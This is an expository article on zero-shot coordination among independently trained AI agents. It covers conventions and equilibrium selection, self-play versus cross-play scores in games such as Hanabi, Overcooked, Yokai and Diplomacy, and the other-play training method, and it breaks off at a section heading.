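# Self-play conventions and zero-shot coordination: whether independently trained AI agents can share rules, including rules of possession

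## Conventions, coordination games and training by self-play

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of building AI agents that work well together the first time they meet, when different people have trained them separately without agreeing on how they should behave. An agent here is any program that observes a situation and chooses actions in it, such as one that steers a robot or plays cards. Agents that learn by practising with copies of themselves often work badly with separately trained agents, even when they work very well with their own copies.

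Two delivery robots approach each other in a corridor, and each must keep to its own left or right. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass and each earns 10 points. If one keeps left and the other keeps right, they end up on the same side, collide and earn 0. Nothing about the corridor favours either side, so a robot cannot work out the correct move from the corridor alone. The correct move depends on what the other robot will do, and the other robot has the same problem.

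### Conventions and the choice among equilibria

People handle such situations with conventions. Drivers in the United States keep right, and they would be just as safe if they all kept left. The standard analysis comes from a 1969 book by the philosopher David Lewis, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out in detail. On Lewis's definition, a regularity in a population's behavior in some recurring situation is a convention if everyone follows it, everyone expects the others to follow it, and everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. Everyone must also prefer that, if all but one person conform, the last person does too. There must be another regularity, incompatible with the first, that people would have wanted to follow on the same terms. Lewis adds that all of this is common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone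 knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

A trained network that always keeps left may not meet Lewis's definition, because it may have no expectations about other robots and no notion that keeping right was possible. Philosophers have found parts of the definition too demanding for people as well. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore attack the common-knowledge condition, and Tyler Burge argues that the participants need not know of any alternative. Burge gives the example of an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language. Their language is still conventional, because they could have learned another that served about as well. A weaker definition therefore suits trained agents better. Under this definition, a convention is a regularity in behaviour that each party does best to follow if the others do, where a different regularity would have served as well. The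 definition also omits Lewis's requirement that each party wants the others to conform, and this omission matters later for rules of possession.

The phrase "does best to follow if the others do" is close to the central idea of game theory, the Nash equilibrium, which is an assignment of strategies to players such that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The corridor has two obvious equilibria, both-left and both-right, and a third in which each robot tosses a coin. If the other robot keeps left with probability p, keeping left earns 10p on average and keeping right earns 10(1 − p). The two are equal when p is one half, so neither robot can improve on tossing a coin if the other does the same. They collide half the time and average 5 points.

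A robot can know all the equilibria and still not know which one to aim for. Game theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three kinds of answer for players who cannot talk beforehand. The first is pure reasoning about the game. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten built the most ambitious such theory, but when two options are perfectly matched, as in the corridor, it recommends randomising between them, which is the 5-point solution. The second is psychology. Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet a friend in New York if the two could not communicate, and most chose noon at Grand Central Station. A focal point, as Schelling called it, is an option that stands out to everyone even though the payoffs do not single it out. The third is experience, since people who meet repeatedly can learn what the others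 do.

Experience alone may not explain how players come to share a convention. Robert Sugden points out that any run of past behaviour fits many patterns, so two players who learn from it must already share some sense of which patterns will continue. In any case, robots meeting for the first time have their training but no experience of each other.

### Why self-play works in chess and fails in corridors

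An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it has observed and done so far. The rule may be probabilistic, such as keeping left nine times in ten. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. In two-player games, agents usually train by self-play, in which an agent plays with copies of itself or with partners trained alongside it. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) defines the goal of self-play as finding the pair of policies (π₁, π₂) that maximises J(π₁, π₂), the expected total reward when players use those two policies together.

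Self-play produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. Those successes depend on a property of two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Such a game may have many equilibria, but they are interchangeable. Suppose that one training run ends in the equilibrium (a, b) and another in (a′, b′). The first player's average result must be the same in both, and we can call it v. Strategy a guarantees the first player at least v against any opponent, because otherwise the second player could gain by abandoning b. Strategy b′ holds the first player to at most v, because otherwise the first player could gain by abandoning a′. When a plays against b′, the average result is therefore exactly v, and neither player loses anything by facing a strategy from a different run.

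An opponent's mistake does a program no harm in a competitive game like this, but a partner's unexpected move can ruin its plan in a cooperative one. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small game trees. In the competitive one, the program picks a branch that would earn it 3 against a perfect opponent, but the human errs and the program gets 7. In the cooperative one, the program picks the branch that leads to the best joint outcome, worth 8, assuming the human will make the matching move. The human does something else, and both get 1, the worst result in the tree.

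Equilibrium strategies aren't interchangeable in the corridor either. If the first robot comes from a both-left run and the second from a both-right run, they crash, although each is playing its part in a good equilibrium. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give a nearly identical example, in which each self-play run would settle at random on swerving left or right, so robots from different runs would collide half the time.

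Self-play can also settle on a poor equilibrium. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes one in which no player tries to send information and every player ignores what the others do send. A player who starts signalling alone gains nothing because the others ignore the signals, and there is no benefit in paying attention to players who send nothing useful. This failure shows up in training as a low score, whereas a clash between two good conventions shows up only when agents from separate runs play together.

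### Measuring the mismatch

Researchers therefore train several times and mix the results. A training run, or seed, is one complete training from its own random starting point, and two runs of the same code can end in different policies. The self-play score is the average reward of agents paired with the partners they were trained with. The cross-play score is the average reward of agents paired with partners from a separate training. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the usual formulas. With S runs, and J(i, j) for the average reward when run i supplies the first player and run j the second:

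self-play score = (1/S) × the sum of J(i, i) over all runs i

cross-play score = 1/(S(S − 1)) × the sum of J(i, j) over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j

self-play gap = self-play score − cross-play score

Here is an invented example with three runs of one method.

| | Second player from run A | Second player from run B | Second player from run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First player from run A** | 20 | 4 | 18 |
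| **First player from run B** | 6 | 19 | 2 |
| **First player from run C** | 16 | 2 | 21 |

The self-play score is the mean of the diagonal, (20 + 19 + 21)/3 = 20. The other six entries add up to 48, so the cross-play score is 48/6 = 8, and the self-play gap is 12. The two entries for A and B differ (4 in one order, 6 in the other) because the players may have different roles in the game, so both orders count.

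No pairing in the table scores near the average of 8. Runs A and C have evidently found nearly the same convention and get 16 or 18 together, while B has found another and fails with both. Wolski and colleagues saw this kind of clustering in their own experiments and warn that a handful of runs can miss some of the clusters. A small gap doesn't show that a method is good, because agents that stand still and earn nothing have a gap of zero. A good method has a high cross-play score, and the gap helps to explain a low one.

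### The zero-shot coordination problem

Hu and colleagues consider several designers who independently build agents for cooperative games they cannot foresee. The designers cannot coordinate the policies that training produces, but they can agree beforehand on a learning rule, a procedure that takes the description of a game and returns a policy for it. Hu and colleagues ask, "what learning rule should these designers agree on?" Their example is self-driving cars from several firms, which meet in new traffic situations every day.

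Treutlein and colleagues describe the test as a procedure in which every designer trains a whole team with the recommended algorithm and keeps only one member. The remaining agents then play one episode together. Zero-shot coordination means succeeding at the first meeting with an independently trained partner that was also built to coordinate with strangers.

Designers could cheat by agreeing on the learning rule "train as you like, then always keep left", and their agents would never crash in the corridor. Hu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the designers share no labels for actions or observations, so one designer's "left" might be another's "action 2". Treutlein and colleagues found that this assumption still allows arbitrary agreements of another kind. They suggest instead that designers may share high-level ideas for an algorithm but no code, parameters or random seeds.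 They offer this as an informal starting point, and the boundary between a high-level idea and a convention is not obvious.

In a similar but older problem, ad hoc teamwork, an agent must fit into an existing team, such as a robot joining a football team. Its partner may be any agent, including one that nobody designed to play with strangers. The newcomer's designer looks for the best response to the range of team-mates it is likely to meet, and the newcomer usually learns about them as it plays. Zero-shot coordination assumes more about the partner and allows no further training once the two have met, although a policy may include ways of adapting during the game.

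The two problems can call for opposite behaviour. If the corridor robots can also stop and edge past each other slowly, doing so earns 9 points because it takes longer, and it works only if both robots do it. Self-play robots ignore this option because passing on matching sides earns 10, and half of them learn to keep left and half right. An ad hoc robot that will meet this population should pick a side and accept an average of 5, because edging would earn it nothing. Designers who all want their robots to work with robots they haven't trained with should choose edging, since it has no equivalent alternative, as left and right do, and it earns 9 every time. Treutlein and colleagues make the same comparison with a game about pulling levers.

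Zero-shot coordination is an equilibrium selection problem, and *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) also describes it that way. The people who train the agents make the choice, rather than the agents themselves. In game theory, equilibrium selection also covers players who disagree about which equilibrium is best, whereas agents in zero-shot coordination share every reward.

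### The test games

Most of the experiments use one of four cooperative games.

Hanabi is a card game for two to five players, in which each player sees everyone's cards except their own. The 50 cards come in five colours, with ranks from 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one stack per colour in rising order. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out all the cards in one partner's hand that match. Each hint uses up one of eight shared tokens, and discarding a card restores one. If a player plays a card that does not fit, the team loses one of its three lives. Each card in a stack scores a point, for a maximum of 25, but a team that loses all its lives scores 0. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify every useful card by colour and rank. A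 hint therefore has to convey more than its literal content, as when a partner takes "this card is red" to also mean "play it now".

In the version of Overcooked that Carroll and colleagues built from the video game, two cooks share a small grid-shaped kitchen. They place three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it, which earns both of them 20 points. In one cramped kitchen, the cooks mostly have to avoid bumping into each other, while in another, neither can serve a soup without the other's help. Both cooks can see the whole kitchen, so neither has anything to tell the other. This makes Overcooked a weaker test of conventions than its popularity suggests. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) traced most of the failures between separately trained agents to positions the agents had not met in training.

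OvercookedV2, their replacement, adds information that the cooks need to communicate. Each cook sees only the nearby squares. The game draws a recipe at random, and in the layouts designed to test coordination, only one cook can see the indicator that displays it. A wrong dish can lose points. In some kitchens, the informed cook can press a button that shows the recipe to the partner for a small penalty. A private signal, such as an onion left on a particular counter, carries no penalty, but a stranger would not understand it. Other kitchens have no button, and the cooks must work out a signal during the game from whether their deliveries succeed or from which ingredient the partner puts in the pot.

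Yokai is a card game about memory and inference. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026), in *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, adapted it for research because recent methods had brought cross-play in Hanabi close to perfect. The players start with a layout of face-down cards, nine in three colours or sixteen in four, and try to gather each colour into one connected group. On each turn, a player looks privately at two cards and moves a card in the layout. The player then either turns a hint card face up or places a face-up hint card on a card in the layout, which fixes that card in place. A hint may show several colours, and it need not be true.

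A Yokai player may end the game instead of taking a turn. If every colour is grouped, each hint card still face down scores 5 points, each one turned up but not placed scores 2, and each placed one adds 1 if it is correct or subtracts 1 if it is wrong. With four hint cards, a team that places all of them correctly gets 4 points, while a team that stops with two still face down and two correctly placed gets 12. If any colour is still split, the team gets none of these points. Stopping early therefore helps only if a player can infer from a partner's moves where the unseen cards lie. Gessler and colleagues found large gaps between self-play and cross-play scores in OvercookedV2 for the methods they tried, as did Ruhdorfer and colleagues in Yokai. Chirra and colleagues have since reached high cross-play scores in both games with language models that write their policies as computer programs.

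## How self-play settles on arbitrary conventions

### A small tilt grows into a rule

Suppose the corridor robots earn 1 for passing safely and 0 for colliding. The first robot keeps left with probability p and the second with probability q. They pass safely if both keep left, which has probability pq, or if both keep right, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The expected reward is therefore

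J = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Many training algorithms change a policy in the direction that raises expected reward fastest, which is the gradient. If p changes while q stays fixed, J changes at the rate q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. This rate is positive when the second robot keeps left more than half the time, so training makes the first robot keep left more often. When the second robot favours the right, the rate is negative and p falls. By the same reasoning, the rate for q is 2p − 1, so training shifts each robot towards the side its partner already favours.

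At p = q = 1/2 both rates are zero, so training that began exactly at this coin-tossing equilibrium, with exact gradients, would never leave it. In practice, random starting weights put a network at something like 0.51 or 0.49, and estimating the gradient from a sample of episodes adds errors. Either is enough to move training away from the equilibrium. Let x = p − 1/2 and y = q − 1/2 be the two robots' tilts towards the left. An update with step size η adds 2ηy to x and 2ηx to y, which multiplies the sum of the tilts by 1 + 2η and their difference by 1 − 2η. The partners therefore come to agree, and their shared tilt grows exponentially.

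If η = 0.1 and both robots start with a 0.51 probability of keeping left, their tilt away from 0.5 grows by a fifth with each update, and after 22 updates both always keep left. If they both start at 0.49, they end up always keeping right. If they start on opposite sides, at 0.53 and 0.49, the larger tilt determines the convention, and the second robot favors left after two updates. A neural network usually produces its probabilities through a function that flattens out near 0 and 1, which slows the final approach to either value but doesn't change the direction.

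The game favours neither side, so the first tilt is random, and about half of all training runs end on the left and half on the right. Robots trained together earn 1, but robots from separate runs pass safely only half the time. With n equivalent options the reward is J = p₁q₁ + … + pₙqₙ, and training shifts probability towards the options that the partner picks more often than average. Each run ends on a single option, so two separate runs match one time in n. If a task contains several independent choices, the chances of matching multiply, so two runs that each settle five two-way choices at random have one chance in 32 of agreeing on all of them.

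In the nearest published experiment, by Hu and colleagues, two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Over 30 runs with exact gradients, self-play agents learned to score 1 with their own partners but failed with agents from other runs, whom they would match by chance about one time in nine. Strangers could have coordinated on the 0.9 lever because it is the only one with a different reward, but self-play tends to abandon it. When both players choose each lever with equal probability, the gradient is 0.09 for the 0.9 lever and 0.10 for each of the others, so the 0.9 lever's probability falls from the first update.

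### Private signals in Hanabi and OvercookedV2

For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues used the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), a self-play method that had the best reinforcement learning scores in the game at the time. They trained twelve agents, using four network designs with three random seeds each, and had every pairing play 10,000 games. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their training partners, but 2.52 with the other agents.

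To see what had gone wrong, Hu and colleagues took the SAD agent with the best cross-play score and the partner it did worst with. They ran each in self-play for 1,000 games and tabulated how it responded to every kind of hint. One agent hinted the fifth colour to get its partner to discard the first card in the hand, but the other responded to that hint by playing its second card. If the first agent gives this hint to the second, its partner plays the wrong card instead of discarding, which can lose the team a life. The five colours are interchangeable under the rules, so there is no reason in the game to prefer either meaning.

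How far scores fall in cross-play depends a good deal on how the agents are trained. Hu and colleagues also trained SAD agents to predict, as an extra task, whether a card was playable, discardable or unknown. Self-play scores stayed about the same, at 24.09, but cross-play scores rose to 17.65. Hu and colleagues suggest that the extra task pushes all the agents to act on what the hints literally establish. For a trial with people, they downloaded a self-play agent from earlier work that scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random seed. They had picked it for its cross-play score, so its result somewhat overstates how well the method usually does. With 20 members of a board game club, it averaged only 9.15 points, and the human and agent lost all their lives in 85% of the games. Separate runs can therefore settle on nearly the same conventions even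 when people do not share them.

Gessler and colleagues trained ten plain self-play runs in each of six OvercookedV2 kitchens. The table gives the average scores for five of them.

| How the uninformed cook can learn the recipe | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Partner presses a button, small kitchen | 154 | −55 |
| Partner presses a button, ring-shaped kitchen | 164 | −12 |
| Deliveries succeed or fail, small kitchen | 145 | −81 |
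| Deliveries succeed or fail, wide kitchen | 194 | −30 |
| Partner puts an ingredient in the pot, small kitchen | 172 | 36 |

In the sixth kitchen, a wide version of the previous one, the cross-play score was 40 and the gap was 140. The averages fall below zero because the game deducts points for wrong dishes. Recordings show self-play agents signalling the recipe by leaving an ingredient on the middle counter. With an unfamiliar partner, they stall or repeatedly deliver the wrong soup.

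Self-play favours the private signal because using it carries no penalty, unlike pressing the button, just as it favours the levers with a reward of 1 over the one with a reward of 0.9. Cross-play held up best where the cooks communicate through the pot, perhaps because adding an ingredient is also a step in the recipe, so a stranger can make some sense of it.

### Diplomacy, where players also compete

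Partners in Hanabi and Overcooked share every reward, but the seven players in the board game Diplomacy compete for control of Europe. A player wins outright by holding 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. All the players write their orders at the same time. A unit may support a neighbouring unit's move, including another player's, but the support works only if it names the exact move that the neighbour makes. In the "no-press" version the players cannot talk, so allies have to guess each other's orders. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) points out that two allies may do equally well whichever of them attacks and whichever supports. A player who always makes one of these choices will fail among players who always make the other.

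Their agent, DORA, learned the game from self-play alone. They tested it in games that placed one copy of an agent among six copies of another. The other agents included DipNet, a network trained on human games; SearchBot, which adds a search over possible moves to a network of that kind; and an agent that started from networks trained on human games and then improved through self-play, labelled "human-start" below. A player's score is the square of its supply-centre count divided by the sum of all seven players' squared counts, so equally strong players would average 14.3%.

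| One copy of | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots | Among six human-start agents | Among six DORAs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DipNet** | – | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| **SearchBot** | 49.4% | – | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| **Human-start** | 45.6% | 36.3% | – | 3.2% |
| **DORA** | 22.8% | 11.0% | 2.2% | – |

Skill alone does not explain how well an agent scores. A single SearchBot does very badly among six DORAs, but a single DORA among six SearchBots also gets less than an even share. The human-start agent is strong enough to score 36.3% among SearchBots, but it scores only 3.2% among DORAs. Even when both sides were DORA, a single agent from one training run did badly among six from another, scoring 7.5% in one direction and 3.2% in the other.

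Bakhtin and colleagues also trained DORA on a two-player version, France against Austria, with the same map and rules for orders. It averaged 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. Equilibria are interchangeable in a two-player zero-sum game like this one, so learning from self-play alone did no harm. With seven players, equilibria need not be interchangeable, and the scores fit the idea that DORA had found one far from human play. They don't prove it, because the six copies trained with play like one another's and the lone agent did not, so it will often face positions that never came up in its training. The scores also don't show which orders the agents disagreed about.

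### A driving task in which separate runs agree

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, found that simulated cars drove almost equally well among cars from their own training run and cars from other runs. They first trained a network to imitate human drivers in Boston, then trained it further by self-play in a simulator built from the map of Singapore, where traffic keeps left. A car received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and a penalty of 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. Wang and colleagues repeated the self-play stage with five random seeds and tested all 25 pairings at 19 points in training. At the point with the highest success rate, cars reached their goals 94.3% of the time, whether the other cars came from their own run or another. The two rates differed by no more than 0.3 percentage points at any of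 the 19 points.

Some feature of this task must determine which of the possible solutions self-play reaches. The map is an obvious candidate because it records the direction of traffic, and the simulator places the cars and their goals on its lanes, so the choice between left and right is no longer open as it was in the corridor. Wang and colleagues credit the human data. All five runs start from the same imitation of a human driver, and training penalises them for departing from it. In the matching game, this would be like starting every run at, say, p = 0.7, so that they are all biased towards the same option.

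Self-play on a new map can override a convention learned from human data, at least for which side of the road to drive on. A network that had learned from drivers in Singapore kept left when Wang and colleagues first put it on Boston roads, and in one scene two cars met head-on within four seconds. After self-play on the Boston map, the cars in that scene kept right and all of them reached their goals. The human data may have more influence on finer matters, such as who gives way in a merge. Wang and colleagues also trained agents on the Singapore map without any human data, and these reached their goals about 99% of the time. Cross-play between such runs would separate the effect of the map from the effect of imitation, but the cross-play tests covered only the runs that began with human data.

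The success rate also fell when the surrounding cars replayed the recorded paths of human drivers. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the loss of conventions from self-play, such as merging on the assumption that the other car will make room. But a recorded car cannot react, so some drop would be likely even if the agent drove exactly as people do.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) tested self-play agents with no human data in the same kind of recorded traffic. These agents caused a collision in 2.1% of 10,000 scenes. The rate was 0.7% for agents trained to stay close to a model of 30 minutes of human driving, and 0.6% with three hours. Cornelisse and colleagues describe the driving style of pure self-play as a set of "alien" conventions, but much of the difference they report is speed. The agents without human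 data finished a scene in 38 time steps on average, and the others took 64. The training reward is worth more the sooner it arrives, so an agent benefits from hurrying whatever the other drivers do. That makes hurrying a poor example of a convention. Both kinds of agent completed about 97% of the scenes without colliding or leaving the road. Ordinary traffic on a mapped road may leave fewer choices open than a hint in Hanabi does.

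### Other causes of a self-play gap

Wolski and colleagues read a large gap as a sign that agents rely too heavily on arbitrary conventions. Gessler and colleagues say it can also come from weak policies or from brittle ones, which play well in familiar situations but fail in new ones.

A weak agent can create a gap between self-play and cross-play scores even when no conventions are involved. Suppose that four of five runs score 20 in every pairing among themselves, and the fifth has learned nothing and scores 0 with everyone, including its own partner. The self-play score is 80/5 = 16. Of the 20 ordered pairings between different runs, 12 score 20 and 8 score 0, so the cross-play score is 12 and the gap is 4. In Hanabi, the SAD agents' average self-play score was close to 24, so weakness does not explain their gap. A single odd agent does not explain it either, since removing the worst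 of the twelve raised their cross-play score only from 2.52 to 3.02. Among the agents with the extra prediction task, however, removing the worst agent raised the cross-play score from 17.65 to 21.09, so one agent accounted for about half of that gap.

Brittleness is harder to rule out, and Gessler and colleagues built a small game to isolate it. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of N buttons, which lights one of 2N bulbs. Bob sees the bulb and has to name the animal, which he can always work out from whether the bulb's number is odd or even. Ten pairs trained by self-play did well with their own partners and badly with others, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that his own Alice lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with all of them. One way of playing Bob therefore works with all ten Alices, whereas a robot in the corridor cannot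 pick a side that suits both partners who keep left and partners who keep right.

The same distinction explains much of the trouble in the original Overcooked. Gessler and colleagues trained ten runs in the usual way and another ten that began their practice games from positions saved during games between different runs. Each agent practised only with its own partner, so agents from different runs could not develop shared conventions. In a kitchen where neither cook can finish a soup alone, the gap fell from 61 points to 8. In two others it fell from 104 to 44 and from 118 to 71. Unfamiliar positions therefore explain nearly all of the gap in the first kitchen but less than half of it in the third, where Gessler and colleagues suspect that the agents had two equally good strategies to choose from.

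In OvercookedV2, the same training made little difference in the kitchens with a button. The gap went from 210 to 176 in the small kitchen and from 175 to 183 in the ring-shaped one, roughly as expected if the agents had learned conflicting signals. In the small kitchen where the cooks communicate through the pot, the gap fell from 138 to 54. So even a game designed to test conventions partly tests whether agents can cope with unfamiliar positions.

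### Finding a convention inside a policy

*ConventionPlay* (2026) identifies conventions from scores alone, treating a convention as a group of policies that work together. Two policies belong to the same group if their joint score is at most a small margin ε below the lower of their two self-play scores, and to different groups if it is at least a larger margin δ below. In the previous section's invented table of three runs, the self-play scores were 20 for A, 19 for B and 21 for C. A and C together score at most 4 points below 20, while B scores at least 13 points below 19 with either of them. Margins of ε = 4 and δ = 13 therefore put A and C in one group and B in another. A later version of *ConventionPlay* lets the groups overlap, because a policy that adapts to its partner may belong to several.

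This is a useful way to sort partners, but it cannot explain why a pair fails. Alices and Bobs who had settled on different buttons would count as following different conventions, although any Bob could learn all the bulbs. Telling these cases apart requires examining the play itself, as two 2026 studies do in Hanabi.

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, first calculate the chance that a card will fail when played, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. In their example, a player knows that a card is red or blue and ranks from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 would fit. Excluding the copies already visible, eight cards match the hints and three of them fit, so the literal chance of failure is 5/8. The convention gap is the average of this chance over all the cards a player plays,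 minus the share that actually fail.

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap between predicted and actual failure rates tends to zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only the record of the game and the visible cards, and the partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through the literal answers they produce. A partner who picks a card at random and names its colour meets this last condition. Every order of the deck that fits the record is then equally likely, so the calculated risks are correct whichever cards the player chooses. A reckless player would fail often, but only as often as predicted. If the gap does not tend to zero and the first two conditions hold, the partner's choices must have carried information beyond their literal content.

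In 425 games between people on the website hanab.live, the predicted failure rate was 31.4% and the actual rate was 5.3%, a gap of about 26 percentage points. A deliberately poor program called Flawed had a negative gap, with a predicted rate of 41.8% and an actual rate of 47.1%. This is probably because its partners tended to hint playable cards, so the cards without hints were less likely to be playable than the literal odds, and Flawed played them anyway.

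A positive gap can arise without a convention, because a partner who just hints playable cards also produces one. With such a partner, a simple program that plays whatever card was hinted scored 15.5 points. A gap of zero also proves little, because a player who only plays cards it is certain are playable will always have a gap of zero, however much the partner's hints convey.

Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, break the gap down by situation. Their agents are trained with off-belief learning, which produces agents at a series of levels. Level-1 agents learn to read hints almost literally, and agents at each higher level may read more into them. At level 5, most of the gap comes from cards that an agent plays immediately after a colour hint has pointed to them. A colour hint gives no rank, so by the literal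 odds 41.1% of these plays should fail, but only 0.8% do. The level-5 agents have evidently settled on the rule that a colour hint means "play this card". In the same situation, level-1 agents beat the literal odds by only one percentage point.

Human players use a rule that the agents barely use. When a colour hint points to one card, the player sometimes responds at once by playing a different card that no hint has touched. Going only by what the hints literally say, these plays should fail 69.6% of the time, but they actually fail 5.7% of the time. The pattern matches the "finesse", a move that the website's community teaches. The gap between the two rates is larger for people than for the level-5 agents, even though people average 18.52 points a game and the agents average 24.16, so the gap doesn't simply measure skill.

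The breakdown can also reveal a clash between partners. With a level-1 partner, a level-5 agent still plays cards right after colour hints, but its failure rate on those plays rises from about 1% to 13.3%. The pair averages 19.33 points, compared with 21.09 for two level-1 agents. Fukushima and Puphal found the extra failures concentrated in this one response, whereas a merely brittle policy would probably fail in many kinds of position.

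To measure how much the agents depend on a convention, the researchers blocked it. Whenever a level-5 agent was about to play a card in a chosen situation, the program made it take its next-best action instead. Blocking any frequent play lowers the score somewhat, so they compared the result with blocking random plays equally often. Blocking plays in the situation that contributed most to the gap lowered the score by 0.39 points, compared with 0.27 for random blocking, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Blocking the eight largest contributors together lowered the score by 1.84 points, although their separate reductions add up to only 0.77.

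The agents evidently had other ways to use the same information. When Fukushima and Puphal blocked all immediate responses to colour hints, the average score fell by about 2 points, and the agents made many of the same plays a turn later. When they barred the agents from ever playing a card that had received only colour hints, the average score fell by 5.77 points. A convention can therefore contribute heavily to the gap even if agents can easily replace it.

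This kind of analysis only works in a game where the literal odds can be calculated exactly, which is possible for a deck of cards but much harder for a kitchen or a road. Neither study tested plain self-play agents such as SAD. Hu and colleagues' comparison of how two agents respond to the same hints is still the most direct evidence of clashing conventions behind the cross-play score of 2.52.

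## Other-play: training against relabelled copies

In Hanabi, SAD agents from different training runs failed with one another largely because they had learned different meanings for interchangeable colours. Hu and colleagues proposed other-play, a training method that removes the benefit of such meanings. An agent still practises with a copy of itself, but the copy plays under a random relabelling of the game. If the agent hints red to mean "discard", the copy may follow the same rule with blue in place of red. The signal then fails, so the agent has to learn to play in a way that doesn't depend on which colour is which.

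### Symmetries of a game

A symmetry is a relabelling of a game's actions, observations and states that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged. In the corridor, swapping "left" and "right" is a symmetry, because two robots that keep right do exactly as well as two that keep left. Hu and colleagues give the example of a robot in a square room with its goal in the middle. Flipping the map top to bottom gives the same problem again, as long as the moves "up" and "down" are swapped too. If the goal were nearer the top wall, the flipped map would be a different problem, and only the left-right flip would still be a symmetry.

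Formally, a symmetry φ pairs every state s with a state φ(s), every action a with an action φ(a) and every observation o with an observation φ(o), so that no two share a partner. Three equations must hold throughout the game:

P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a)

R(φ(s), φ(a), φ(s′)) = R(s, a, s′)

O(φ(o) | φ(s), φ(a)) = O(o | s, a)

Here P is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, R is the reward for that step, and O is the probability of observing o. In Hanabi, any reordering of the five colours satisfies all three equations, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 symmetries. Reordering the ranks does not, because a 1 must be played before a 2.

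A symmetry also turns one policy into another. If τ stands for everything an agent has observed and done so far, the relabelled policy φ(π) satisfies

φ(π)(φ(a) | φ(τ)) = π(a | τ)

φ(π) takes the relabelled action in the relabelled situation. If π discards a card after a red hint and φ swaps red and blue, φ(π) discards after a blue hint. The two policies score equally well when each is paired with a copy of itself, so nothing in the game makes self-play favour one over the other.

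### From the lever game to a training objective

In the lever game from the previous section, nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine and score about 0.11 on average with independently trained partners. The symmetries of this game are all the reorderings of those nine levers. The 0.9 lever stays fixed because no other lever gives the same reward.

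Suppose an other-play agent always pulls lever 4. Its relabelled copy pulls a random one of the nine, so the agent earns 0.11 in training too, and not only when it meets a stranger. If it always pulls the 0.9 lever, the relabelling changes nothing and it earns 0.9 every time. More generally, an agent that pulls the 0.9 lever with probability q earns

0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9

which is 0.11 at q = 0 and 0.9 at q = 1. The formula dips in between, with its lowest point at q ≈ 0.11. An agent that starts below that point gains by pulling the 0.9 lever even less, so a training run could in principle get stuck at the bad end. Hu and colleagues' other-play agents did reach the 0.9 lever, both with their own partners and with strangers.

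They also point out that, oddly, strangers can earn more in this game when one lever pays less. When all ten levers pay 1, they can do no better than choose at random and average 0.1. If one lever pays 0.9 instead, they can both choose it and earn 0.9. That lever works as a focal point, like Grand Central Station, but Schelling's subjects relied on knowing New York, whereas other-play uses only the description of the game.

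Hu and colleagues write the objective for two players as

J_OP(π₁, π₂) = the average, over all symmetries φ, of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

They then show that this equals the score of two players who each relabel their own policy at random. The proof needs two facts. Relabelling both players by the same symmetry ψ leaves their score unchanged, because the game itself is unchanged. And if φ runs once through all the symmetries, then so does "first φ, then ψ", just as adding 3 hours to every hour on a clock face gives all the hours again. Therefore

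J_OP(π₁, π₂) = average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

= average over φ and ψ of J(ψ(π₁), ψφ(π₂)), by the first fact

= average over φ and ψ of J(ψ(π₁), φ(π₂)), by the second

The two relabellings in the last line are independent. In effect, each player draws a random symmetry before the game and follows its policy under that relabelling throughout. The resulting policy is called "symmetrised". In the corridor, when "keep left" is symmetrised, each robot keeps left or right with equal probability, so the pair averages 5 points. Edging past slowly is the same under either labelling, so it still scores 9.

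Designers who share no labels cannot avoid this symmetrising. Without shared labels, a learning rule cannot favour lever 4 over lever 7, so its choices will be spread evenly over the nine levers across designers. Hu and colleagues conclude that the designers should all adopt other-play, the rule whose result scores best after this spreading, and that no designer could then gain by being the only one to switch.

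The method takes little extra programming and works with any self-play algorithm. At the start of each practice episode, the program draws a separate random symmetry for each agent. It translates everything the agent observes into that agent's private labels and translates the agent's actions back before they take effect. In Hanabi, one player may see the red cards as green while the other sees them as white, so a rule tied to a particular colour means something different to each player.

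### Hanabi, with agents and with people

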